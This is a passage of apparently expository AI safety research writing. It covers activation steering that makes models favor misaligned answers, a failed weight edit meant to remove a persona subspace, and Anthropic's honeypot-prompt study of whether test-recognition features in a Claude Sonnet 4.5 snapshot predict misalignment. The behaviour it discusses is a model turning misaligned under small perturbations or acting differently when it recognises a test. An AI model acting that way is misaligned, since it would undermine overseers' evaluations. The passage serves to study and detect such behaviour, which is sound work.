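Nadaf used such a measurement to check an edit that was supposed to remove the persona subspace from a model's weights. If the edit had worked, the model should have needed a larger dose before it began to favor misaligned answers, and each further increase should have had less effect. The edited model began to favor misaligned answers at the same dose as the unedited one, 0.15, and its response was slightly steeper. About 97% of the subspace had formed again inside the space that the edit was meant to clear. The test measured the probability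 of prepared answers, and the same vector also works on a model without any bad training. The result therefore shows that the edit left the model as sensitive to the vector as before, but it doesn't show that the model would misbehave unprompted.

A small perturbation that brings out the unsafe behavior is most worrying when ordinary prompts can move the activations just as far in the same direction, because the behavior could then appear without anyone perturbing the model. Anthropic tested whether natural variation in activations predicted misalignment in the earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using ten unsteered replies to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among replies that didn't mention a test, four of the recognition features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. Their activations on the prompts alone were even weaker predictors.
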